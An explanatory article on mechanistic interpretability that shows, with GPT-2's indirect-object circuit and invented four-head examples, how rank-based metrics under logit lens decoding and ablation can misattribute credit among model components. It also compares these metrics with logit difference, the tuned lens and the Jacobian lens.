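# How rank-based metrics misattribute importance to parts of a language model

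## How a prediction is built and how its parts are scored

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these predictions by the computation inside the model. To find out which parts of the network produced a particular prediction, they need a numerical measure for each part. A common choice is the rank of the correct token, which is its position when the tokens are ordered by score, read partway through the computation or after removing some part. Rank is easy to read, but using it can lead researchers to credit the wrong part.

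### A running sum

The language models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, each vector has 768 numbers. The stack contains attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between token positions, so a head at the last word of a prompt can copy forward an earlier name. MLP layers work on each position separately, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates them with transforming features and retrieving facts.

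Scoring depends on the fact that each component adds its output to the vector it reads instead of overwriting it. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the embedding of the input (the vector the model started from) plus the output of every component. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, so its final state at any position is the sum of one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, or 157 vectors in total, leaving aside a few constant bias terms.

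The model then normalises this final state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each vocabulary token. This gives each token a raw score called a logit, for a total of 50,257 logits in GPT-2. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their tokens' probabilities. A difference of 3.56 makes one token about 35 times as probable as the other, since e to the power 3.56 is about 35.

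Normalisation is the awkward step. It divides the state by a factor σ that measures the state's overall size, and every component affects that size, so strictly speaking no component's influence on a logit is independent of the rest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, get round this by holding σ at the value it took when the model actually ran. Everything left is linear, and the logit of a token t splits into separate terms:

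logit(t) = (1/σ) × [ e·w(t) + c₁·w(t) + c₂·w(t) + … + cₙ·w(t) ]

Here e is the embedding, each c is the output of one component, and w(t) is the unembedding direction of token t with the normalisation's learned scaling folded in. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant, but the logit can still be written as a sum. The term c·w(t)/σ is the component's direct logit attribution, the amount its output adds directly to the token's logit. A component's score on the logit difference between a correct and a wrong answer is its attribution for the correct answer minus its attribution for the wrong one. A head that adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" scores 2 on the logit of "Mary" and 0 on the difference.

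Some researchers skip the normalisation and multiply a component's output by the unembedding matrix alone. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) did this in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* and compared the results with those of an intervention that keeps the normalisation. The results differed only in magnitude, which supports using the simpler method to compare heads, but less so to calculate contributions that must add up to the real logit.

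### Rank and partial decoding

The rank of the correct token is the number of vocabulary tokens with a higher logit, so rank 0 means it is the model's top choice. A competing token is one whose logit is close enough to the correct token's to affect its rank. The margin is the correct token's logit minus its strongest competitor's, which is negative if the correct token trails. Rank is 0 exactly when the margin is positive, regardless of its size. Rank changes only when the correct token overtakes another token or another token overtakes it.

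The same definition can be applied to earlier states. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions after layer 6 as after layer 12, so one can compute logits and ranks from the state after layer 6 as if it were the final state. *MicroLens* (2026) defines the logit lens as this method used with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix. Barez and colleagues write the formula without the normalisation. This omission affects ranks less than one might expect. Dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot reorder the tokens, although the learned scaling of individual dimensions can.

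Repeating the decoding at each layer traces the prediction's trajectory through the model. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B, and the token C enters the top 20 at layer 6 but reaches first place only at the final layer. The same decoding also works on a single component's output. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) treats direct logit attribution as the logit lens extended to individual components. The term "partial decoding" covers both scoring the whole state midway and scoring one component's output alone.

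### Removing a component or swapping its output

Unlike decoding, ablation changes the computation. The researcher replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, runs the later layers on the altered state, and compares the result with the original.

A component's score depends on the value that replaces its output. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They instead used averages over a set of reference prompts. Averaging removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they share, so the mean output of a head that copies names still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

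Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produced when the model ran on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To score the MLP layers, for example, a researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves each layer's output. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one MLP layer's output with the saved version, and measures how far the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" move. Repeating the second run for each layer gives every layer a score. The two prompts share a language, a grammar and the kind of fact they call for, so the scores pick out only the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate the components that handle language.

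The clean prompt is the one whose behaviour researchers want to explain, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Researchers can patch clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, or corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, take the first approach, using three runs: a clean run to save activations, a corrupted run as the baseline, and a corrupted run with a single component restored. They score the component by the share of the lost logit difference that comes back, usually between 0 and 1.

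Corrupting activations in a clean run and restoring clean activations in a corrupted run can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the output of either the head or the neuron in an otherwise clean run breaks the completion, so this direction finds both. In a corrupted run of random words, restoring the head's output doesn't recover "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output does, because it already reflects what the head did in the clean run. A researcher who patched only in this second direction would find the neuron and miss the head.

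### Direct and indirect effects

The head in that example does not act directly on the logit of "Prize", and any score has to deal with the difference between direct and indirect effects. A component can affect the logits directly, when its output travels along the residual stream straight to the unembedding matrix. It can also affect them indirectly, when its output feeds later components and changes what they write.

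McGrath and colleagues define the two effects by what the experimenter holds still. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output. Ablation measures the total effect. Direct logit attribution measures the direct one, exactly so when the comparison is with zero and σ stays fixed. Under that same assumption about σ, ablating a component with zero changes a logit as follows:

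change in logit = − (the component's own contribution) + (changes in the contributions of later components)

The second bracket can be positive or negative. Later components may lose input they depend on, which makes the damage worse, or they may offset part of the loss. Researchers call this offsetting compensation or self-repair.

Only components writing at the last token position can directly affect the next-token prediction. Information computed at an earlier token can affect it only if an attention head moves that information to the last position. In the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. A direct logit attribution near zero is therefore poor evidence that a component doesn't affect the prediction.

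Wang and colleagues separate the routes with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen connections. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they give that head its activation from a different prompt, freeze all other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLP layers and normalisations recompute. Their "direct" effects can therefore pass through MLP layers but not through other heads, whereas McGrath and colleagues' stricter definition excludes both.

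### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence on scoring comes from one small task. A typical prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object, and the natural wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 of them. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the subject's on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because other tokens can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model. Some of the gap from 99.3% may come from a stricter test that requires the correct name to outscore the whole vocabulary rather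 than one other name.

Wang and colleagues then identified a circuit for the task, a set of 26 attention heads and their connections that they propose as the mechanism behind it. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages over prompts that name three unrelated people, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLP layers unchanged, so the circuit describes only what the attention heads contribute.

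In effect, the mechanism finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Early heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass this on to the S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject). These attend mostly to the second "John", meaning they draw most of their information from that position, and their output steers the next group, the name movers, away from the first "John". The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to. To test this copying, Wang and colleagues simulated each name mover attending fully to a name. That name was among the top five logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

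The negative name mover heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, which is the reverse of copying. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. The backup name mover heads contribute little in the intact model. The researchers discovered them only after ablating the regular name movers and finding that other heads were doing the copying.

| Head type | Heads (layer.head, counting from 0) | Role | Effect on the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" |
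|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it | Raise it directly |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" | Raise it through the name movers |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to | Lower it directly |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varied; four closely resemble name movers | Small until the name movers are gone |

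Finding these groups took path patching, working backwards from the logits, and much inspection by hand. Zhang and Nanda used a simpler procedure and got a different list. They corrupted the prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", restored one head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect on the logit difference lay two standard deviations from the mean. They found three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers, although all three have the same function.

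Some scores register partial effects, but rank changes only when one token overtakes another. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such a metric can make one of many contributors look like the only important one. So when only one head scores highly, that may reflect the metric rather than the model.

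## How rank turns shared work into one component's credit

The rank of the correct token can be written as a sum over its competitors:

rank = Σ H(logit(t) − logit(correct)), summed over every other token t

H is a step function, equal to 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each competitor therefore adds 0 or 1 to the count, however far ahead or behind it is. A token that leads by 0.01 counts as much as one that leads by 10. Components affect the prediction by changing these distances, which the count discards.

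### A staircase with uneven steps

Suppose the correct token's logit rises while its competitors' logits stay fixed. Its rank drops by one each time it passes a competitor and otherwise stays the same. A plot of rank against the logit is therefore a staircase, steep where many competitors have similar logits and flat where there are none.

*Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* (2021), which uses step functions in the same way to rank images in search results, notes that the slope of a step function is always zero or undefined. Rank therefore doesn't work with methods that depend on slopes. Attribution patching, for instance, quickly estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the metric's slope by the change in the activation. With rank as the metric, it would score practically every component at zero.

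The steps between ranks are very uneven in practice. *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) plots the output logits of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on a question from a reasoning dataset. Most of the logits form a bell curve, but a few are far above it, and the top token's logit is about ten standard deviations above the mean.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 128,256 logits, the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, followed an exact bell curve, and that a component raised one token's logit by a tenth of a standard deviation. Starting from the mean, the token would overtake about 5,100 others. Starting three standard deviations above the mean, it would overtake about 49, and starting at four, one or two. Above five, it would have almost nothing left to overtake except the few outliers. The component adds the same amount to the logit each time, 0.19 if the standard deviation is 1.9, which Tang and colleagues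 treat as typical. But its effect on rank ranges from thousands of places to none, depending on where earlier components had left the token.

Rank also improves when a component lowers the logits of competing tokens. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 12, "John" has 12.5 and everything else is lower. A head that subtracts 1 from "John" moves "Mary" from rank 1 to rank 0 without changing its logit. A head that adds 3 to both names leaves "Mary" at rank 1. Heimersheim and Nanda raise a similar problem with the log probability of the correct answer, which can rise because the model promotes that answer or because it suppresses the other leading ones. They add that promotion and suppression probably use different mechanisms.

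### Four heads and fifty competitors

An invented example shows how rank distorts credit. Four attention heads, A, B, C and D, write to the last token position in that order. The correct token's logit starts at 0. Head A adds 3, and B, C and D add 1 each, so it ends at 6. Fifty competing tokens have logits between 4.1 and 4.9, and all other tokens have logits below 0.

For simplicity, the example assumes that none of the four heads changes the competitors' logits, that removing one head doesn't change the outputs of the others, and that the normalisation factor σ stays the same. Under these assumptions, direct logit attribution is exact, and it gives A half the credit and each of the other three heads a sixth.

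| Head | Adds to the correct token | Logit after this head | Rank after this head | Final logit without this head | Final rank without this head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 50 | 3 | 50 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Decoding after each head in turn gives ranks of 50, 50, 0 and 0. The rank changes only at C, so C gets all the credit, even though it adds exactly as much as B and D and a third as much as A. C changes the rank because it comes after A and B have already brought the token to 4, just below the competitors.

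Removing one head at a time gives a different result. With all four heads in place, the margin over the strongest competitor is 6 − 4.9 = 1.1. Removing A reduces the margin by 3, which is enough to eliminate it, and changes the rank from 0 to 50. Removing any other head reduces the margin by only 1, so the rank stays at 0, and A now gets all the credit while C gets none.

Both measurements are accurate, since the correct token takes the lead at C and loses it without A. But neither measures a component's share of the work.

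The tight cluster of competitors causes this misattribution. If the fifty competitors were evenly spaced between 0 and 6, decoding after each head would give ranks of 25, 17, 8 and 0. The heads would gain 25, 8, 9 and 8 places, close to the 3:1:1:1 ratio of their logit contributions. Removing A would leave the token at rank 25, and removing any other head would leave it at rank 8. Rank can therefore track logit contributions well when competitors are evenly spread over the range that the correct token climbs through. Tang and colleagues plotted a bell curve with outliers, which is far from an even spread.

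### Changing the order and the margin

The result of partial decoding depends on the order of the heads. Any two heads bring the token to 4 at most, so the first two get no credit. If A is one of them, the third head gets all the credit. If A comes third or fourth, A gets all the credit.

Layers run in a fixed order, so a researcher can't rearrange heads from different layers. But heads in the same layer read the same state and write in parallel, so anyone who decodes after each head has to pick an order. If B, C and D were in the same layer, the credit would go to whichever one the researcher listed second. Averaging each head's gain over every possible order, as the Shapley value from game theory does, removes the dependence on order.

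Removing heads from the complete model doesn't involve an order, but the result depends on the margin. In the next table, the order stays as it was and the whole cluster of competitors moves up or down.

| Logits of the 50 competitors | Final margin | Credit from decoding in order | Credit from removing one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 2.9 | 3.1 | A | None |
| 3.1 to 3.9 | 2.1 | B | A |
| 4.1 to 4.9 | 1.1 | C | A |
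| 5.1 to 5.9 | 0.1 | D | A, B, C and D equally |
| 6.1 to 6.9 | −0.9 | None | None |

The heads do the same thing in every row. Only the competing tokens change, which could happen because the prompt has different plausible continuations.

If competitors stay fixed and components don't interact, the correct token loses its top place when a component is removed only if that component's contribution is greater than the margin. Scoring removal by top place therefore separates components that contribute more than the margin from those that contribute less, but does not measure differences within either group. With a margin of 0.1, A gets the same score as heads that contribute a third as much. With a margin of 3.1, no head gets any credit, although removing A and B together would put the token back at rank 50.

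The rule also applies to the indirect-object task. On a prompt where "Mary" leads "John" by the average of 3.56 logits, removing a head would put "John" ahead only if that head contributed more than 3.56 logits to the difference. A head that contributed a quarter of the difference would appear to do nothing, because "Mary" would still rank above "John" without it.

### The same errors in real models

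Under partial decoding, C looks like all that matters because it happens to push the token over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this error and also describe the reverse. A discrete metric, meaning one that moves in steps, can make significant contributors look unimportant because none of them is enough on its own to cross a threshold, as happens to B, C and D under removal.

A patching experiment on GPT-2 medium illustrates the problem by plotting several metrics by layer for the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Rank jumps around layer 15, as the logit passes the thresholds for rank 1 and rank 0, but doesn't reflect the logit's other changes. The probability of the answer jumps near layer 17, where the logit difference between the right and wrong answers rises only modestly. A researcher looking for the layer where the answer appears would pick one near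 layer 15 from the rank curve and a later one from the probability curve. The experiment uses a single prompt, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

The problem matters most when components share the work, and there is evidence that they often do. *Summing Up the Facts* found that models recall facts through several distinct mechanisms, each insufficient alone, whose contributions add up to the correct answer. If the answer's rank jumps to 0 as these contributions are added, the jump must coincide with one of them, even though several were needed to produce the answer.

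Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a case where the work is spread more thinly. Their model, Laya, is a 421-million-parameter encoder that scores a set of answer options instead of generating text. Each option has a name and a description. When the researchers moved each name onto another option's description, one fine-tuned version still chose the option with the originally correct name on 66.9% of a 320-question sample. They then blocked attention to each option's name from its marker, the token where the model reads out the option's score. Blocking it in four of the 28 layers cut the rate by about 51 percentage points, to 16.2%. The largest effect of any single head was 8.8 points, and the ten strongest heads together accounted for only 29% of the summed effect.

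That rate depends only on which option ranks first, so a head could shift the scores noticeably without changing the rate. The two interventions aren't directly comparable, because removing a head deletes its whole output, while blocking attention cuts one kind of connection in every head of the four layers. Still, the results show that a search for one decisive head would have failed here, even though the heads together had a large effect.

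Researchers also use jumps in rank to locate where a model makes a decision. Aravindan and Kejriwal (*The Hard Decision Layer*, 2026) applied the logit lens to four models answering multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they ranked the four option labels against one another and averaged the rank of the option the model finally chose. They define the hard decision layer as the one where this average improves most. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, it was layer 25 on all four datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the average rank improved at that layer from 2.42, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, to 1.01, where 1 is first place. Accuracy rose from 26% to 87%.

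This is good evidence that the order of the options settles at layer 25, but weaker evidence that layer 25 contributes most of the logit differences behind that order. Each option has only three competitors, and if their logits are close, a small addition can reorder all four. A layer that adds the last small part of a gradual build-up can therefore cause the same jump in rank as a layer that produces the whole difference. A jump in the average over 100 questions makes a purely gradual build-up less likely, because the order would probably change at different layers for different questions. Plotting the logit margin at each layer would test this more directly.

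The result is also less clear-cut for other models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 24% before the hard decision layer and 63% after it, but reached 80% by the final layer, so many answers were still changing. Under the definition, a model has a hard decision layer no matter how gradual the change is. On SuperGPQA, this was layer 23 for the original Llama model and layer 18 after fine-tuning, although Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the layer as unaffected by fine-tuning.

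### Top-k accuracy, reciprocal rank and log rank

Many researchers report a quantity derived from rank, such as top-1 accuracy, instead of rank itself. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token has rank 0. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses it as the main score when removing increasing numbers of attention heads, but also stores logits and probabilities so that others can try different metrics.

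Top-k accuracy, also called hits at k, is the share of prompts on which the correct token is among the k highest-ranked tokens. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses k = 100 to test whether language-model agents that give in to a majority still represent the entity behind their original answer. The top 100 tokens are only 0.04% to 0.08% of the tested models' vocabularies.

Reciprocal rank is 1/(rank + 1) when ranks start at 0. It equals 1 for the top token, 1/2 for the next and nearly 0 for most of the vocabulary. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) uses it alongside log probability to measure a model's confidence in the correct answer. Log rank is the logarithm of rank + 1. With base 2, halving rank + 1 lowers log rank by 1.

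These measures give very different weights to the same movement:

| Measure | Rank 20,000 to 10,000 | Rank 50 to 0 | Rank 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places gained | 10,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Gain in top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain in top-10 accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain in reciprocal rank | 0.00005 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Fall in log rank (base 2) | 1.00 | 5.67 | 1.00 |

The choice of metric can decide whether an experiment finds anything. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) tracked the rank of correct answers by layer in a model based on Mamba-2, a non-transformer architecture. "Two plus two equals four" was the only prompt where the correct answer reached first place. Capital cities levelled off between third and fifth place. Top-1 accuracy for those capitals would be zero at every layer, no matter how much their rank had improved.

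None of these measures corrects the misattribution in the four-head example. Decoding in order still gives C all the credit, whether the score is a gain of 1 in top-1 accuracy, 0.98 in reciprocal rank or 5.67 in log rank. Each is calculated from rank alone, so if A leaves the rank at 50, none of them changes. Rescaling the rank changes the size of C's gain but can't recover changes that happened while the rank stayed the same.

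### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually average a component's score over many prompts, and a few extreme ranks can dominate the result. Suppose that in a set of 100 prompts, one component moves the correct token from rank 20,000 to 10,000 on a single prompt, and a second component moves it from rank 50 to 0 on the other 99. The first gains 10,000 places in total and the second gains 4,950. By mean rank the first component looks about twice as important, even though the second makes the correct token the model's top choice on 99 prompts and the first does so on none.

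Those 10,000 places may also reflect a small change in the logit. If GPT-2's 50,257 logits followed a bell curve, moving from rank 20,000 to 10,000 would require raising the logit by about 0.59 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.9, that is about 1.1 logits, roughly what head C adds in the four-head example.

This problem is familiar from link prediction, a task in which a system ranks thousands of candidates to fill in a missing part of a fact. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) compare the usual averages in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*. Mean rank gives more weight to the worst-ranked cases, and mean reciprocal rank to the best-ranked ones. Hits at k counts all misses equally, whether they are just outside the top k or thousands of places below it. They consider the geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging log rank,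 the best compromise. In the 100-prompt example, the two components together move the mean rank from 249.5 to 100. The geometric mean of the token's position, counting the top as 1, goes from 54 to 1.1, which describes what happened on most prompts much better.

Researchers agree less about reciprocal rank. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation* (2020) advises against relying on it because of what it calls serious flaws, but Hoyt and colleagues note that others dispute this criticism.

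Average ranks are also hard to compare between models with different vocabularies, since rank 1,000 is relatively closer to the top among 262,144 tokens than among 50,257. Hoyt and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each average so that a perfect result scores 1 and random ordering scores 0. Rescaling can reverse a comparison. The link-prediction model TuckER had a higher mean reciprocal rank on Nations, a dataset with only 14 candidates, than on the much larger WN18-RR, but after rescaling it did better on WN18-RR. *Silent Dissent* instead controls for chance by subtracting the hit rate of an unrelated control entity.

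Averaging accuracy over many prompts smooths out the abrupt change from correct to incorrect, because different prompts have different margins. Suppose the margins of 100 prompts are evenly spread between 0 and 4. Removing a head that contributes 3 makes the model answer incorrectly on 75 of them, and removing a head that contributes 1 does so on 25, which matches the 3:1 ratio of their contributions. If all the margins lie between 1 and 3 instead, removing the first head makes the model fail on all 100 prompts, and removing the second makes it fail on none. The change in average accuracy therefore depends on the spread of margins in the test set as well as the component's contribution, so two researchers who test the same head on easier and harder prompts could disagree about whether it matters.

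### The case for rank

Despite these problems, rank remains a standard way to read a model's intermediate states. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual logit lens display as a grid of layers and token positions. Each cell shows the top token and one number, which may be the token's probability, the token's rank or the entropy of the whole distribution.

Rank doesn't require a researcher to choose a wrong answer for comparison. If a component promotes "the" above both "Mary" and "John", the rank of "Mary" changes but the logit difference between the two names doesn't. Rank is therefore useful when a prompt has many plausible continuations, or when the researcher doesn't know in advance what the model will confuse with the right answer.

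Rank also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the logits, although that scale can change the probabilities a great deal. This makes rank convenient for comparing states whose logits differ in scale, such as those from different layers or models.

Rescaling the logits doesn't change their rank, so rank-based metrics also miss components that work by changing the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer, which have large output weights but very little direct effect on the logits. They act mainly through the final normalisation, where they change how confident the model is. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages, one neuron at a time, and the model's prediction error rose each time.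 When they repeated the test on a version of the model retrained to use a fixed number in place of the normalisation's varying scale, the effect disappeared. A rank-based metric would give a score of zero to a neuron that acts purely by rescaling the logits, even though the neuron measurably improves the model's predictions.

The strongest argument for rank is its direct link to what the model produces. If the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, it outputs the correct token whenever that token has rank 0. Probability doesn't give the same guarantee. A token with a probability of 1% may be the model's first choice if the remaining 99% is spread thinly, or it may have as many as 98 tokens ahead of it. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls rank a more direct proxy than probability for the token the model is likely to generate.

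They used the rank of the output token at each layer, along with entropy and other logit lens measurements, to predict whether a model's answer was right. For LLaMA 2 13B on trivia questions, the predictions were 77.9% accurate, compared with 59.1% for always guessing the more common outcome. Rank was one of several inputs, so the result doesn't show how much rank helped. Predicting whether an answer is right also doesn't require dividing credit between components, so the errors in the four-head example wouldn't necessarily matter.

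Heimersheim and Nanda match the metric to the purpose of the experiment. In exploratory work, researchers patch components one at a time to find out which ones are involved. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for this because they register partial contributions. In confirmatory work, researchers patch many components at once to check that a proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour. The answer should then be close to yes or no, and a discrete metric can suit the question because, "in some sense accuracy *is* the metric we care about".

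Even then, a discrete metric provides only limited evidence. If accuracy is already zero, further damage can't lower it, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses log probability for this reason. The four-head example shows a different limit. Suppose a researcher proposes that A, B and C form the whole circuit and tests this by removing D. The correct token reaches 5 and keeps rank 0, so the proposal passes. A proposal of A, B and D, or of A, C and D, would also pass. Each set of three is enough to produce the right answer, but each leaves out a head that contributes as much as each of two heads it includes.

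## What goes wrong when rank is read from intermediate states

The four-head example assumed that a researcher can read the correct token's logit accurately after every head. In a real model, that reading can be wrong. Logits computed partway through are the ones the model would produce if it stopped there, but training only optimizes the final logits.

### The logit lens step by step

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). To find the correct token's rank after a given layer, a researcher takes four steps:

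1. Run the model on the prompt and save h, the residual stream at the last token position after that layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to h, as if h were the final state.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W, which gives every vocabulary token a logit.
4. Count the tokens whose logit is higher than the correct token's.

The second and third steps amount to a short formula:

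logit lens(h) = W · norm(h)

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compare this with what the model really computes. The final state is h plus everything the later layers add, so the real logits are:

final logits = W · norm(h + outputs of all later layers)

The logit lens sets the outputs of all later layers to zero. Like zero ablation, it therefore leaves out any average output that the unembedding matrix relies on.

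The original post plotted, layer by layer, the rank of the token that GPT-2 finally ranked first, which is not always the correct token. In most cases that token already ranked high by the middle layers, even where another token was still ahead.

A researcher can also decode the running state after each head, as in the four-head example, or decode one head's output alone. Rank is a poor summary of a single head's output because it doesn't measure how much the head changes each logit. Suppose one head adds 0.02 to the logit of "Mary" and less to every other token, so its output alone puts "Mary" at rank 0. Another head adds 3 to "Mary" and 3.1 to "her", which puts "Mary" at rank 1. The first head gets the better rank, although the second adds 150 times as much to the correct token.

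Applying the final normalisation to one head's output makes this worse, because it rescales strong and weak outputs to the same size. To preserve their relative sizes, the researcher has to divide by the normalisation factor σ computed from the full state, as direct logit attribution does.

### Why a jump at a head is weak evidence

Suppose the correct token moves from rank 40 to rank 0 when a researcher adds a head's output to the running state. The head may have supplied only the last small part of the token's logit. Even if it supplied most of the logit, the final answer may not depend on the head, because later components could remove what it wrote or write the same token themselves. Decoding the intermediate states of one run doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer without the head, because decoding changes nothing in the run.

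The opposite error is also possible, because a model can hold the information it needs while the answer's rank is still poor. In an example from *interpreting GPT*, the prompt contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats its first three words. GPT-2 correctly predicts that "plasma" comes next, but the token's rank stays poor until the last few layers. Nostalgebraist concludes that the model keeps a representation of the word detailed enough to copy, and retrieves it only at the end. A researcher who followed the rank would credit the last layers and overlook whatever stored the word.

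### Early states may use different coordinates

The logit lens assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing after layer 6 as after layer 12, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its state arbitrarily at each layer. It would make the same predictions, but its intermediate states would decode to nonsense.

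There are reasons to expect this problem to be smaller in real models. Each layer adds to the state, so directions stay the same unless a layer changes them. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Still, the logit lens works much better on some models than on others. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation in more than half the layers. On a sample text, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

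They also measured how the dimensions of the state vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B. After they excluded two outlier dimensions, the pattern changed smoothly across layers, and layers further apart differed more. So a jump in rank may mark the layer where information moves into the final layer's coordinates, and the model could have worked out the answer ten layers earlier.

**The tuned lens.** Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to learn a correction for each layer:

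tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

The matrix A translates the state into the final layer's coordinates, and the vector b stands in for the average output that the logit lens leaves out. The researchers kept the model fixed and trained A and b to make the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities from the logit lens differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M differ from those of the far larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted the next token better in all the model families tested. Removing the directions it relied on most also tended to affect the model's output disproportionately.

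The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can learn to predict an answer from early clues. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars on the way to the answer "red". The tuned lens already ranked "red" first at layer 38 and kept it there, while the paper's own method decoded "color", then "Mars", then "red". With the tuned lens, a component can therefore get credit for the answer when it only supplied a clue that let the lens predict that answer.

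**The Jacobian lens.** That method, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, measures what a change in the state would do to the output. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final state for a tiny change in one number of the intermediate state. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

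Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

They used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The lens multiplies the state by J instead of running the later layers, then decodes as usual. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged.

Like the tuned lens, this method approximates the later layers with a linear map, but it uses a Jacobian instead of a fitted regression. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains that a regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions that the model will only reach later. A Jacobian measures the effect of increasing the concept itself by an amount too small to trigger that further processing.

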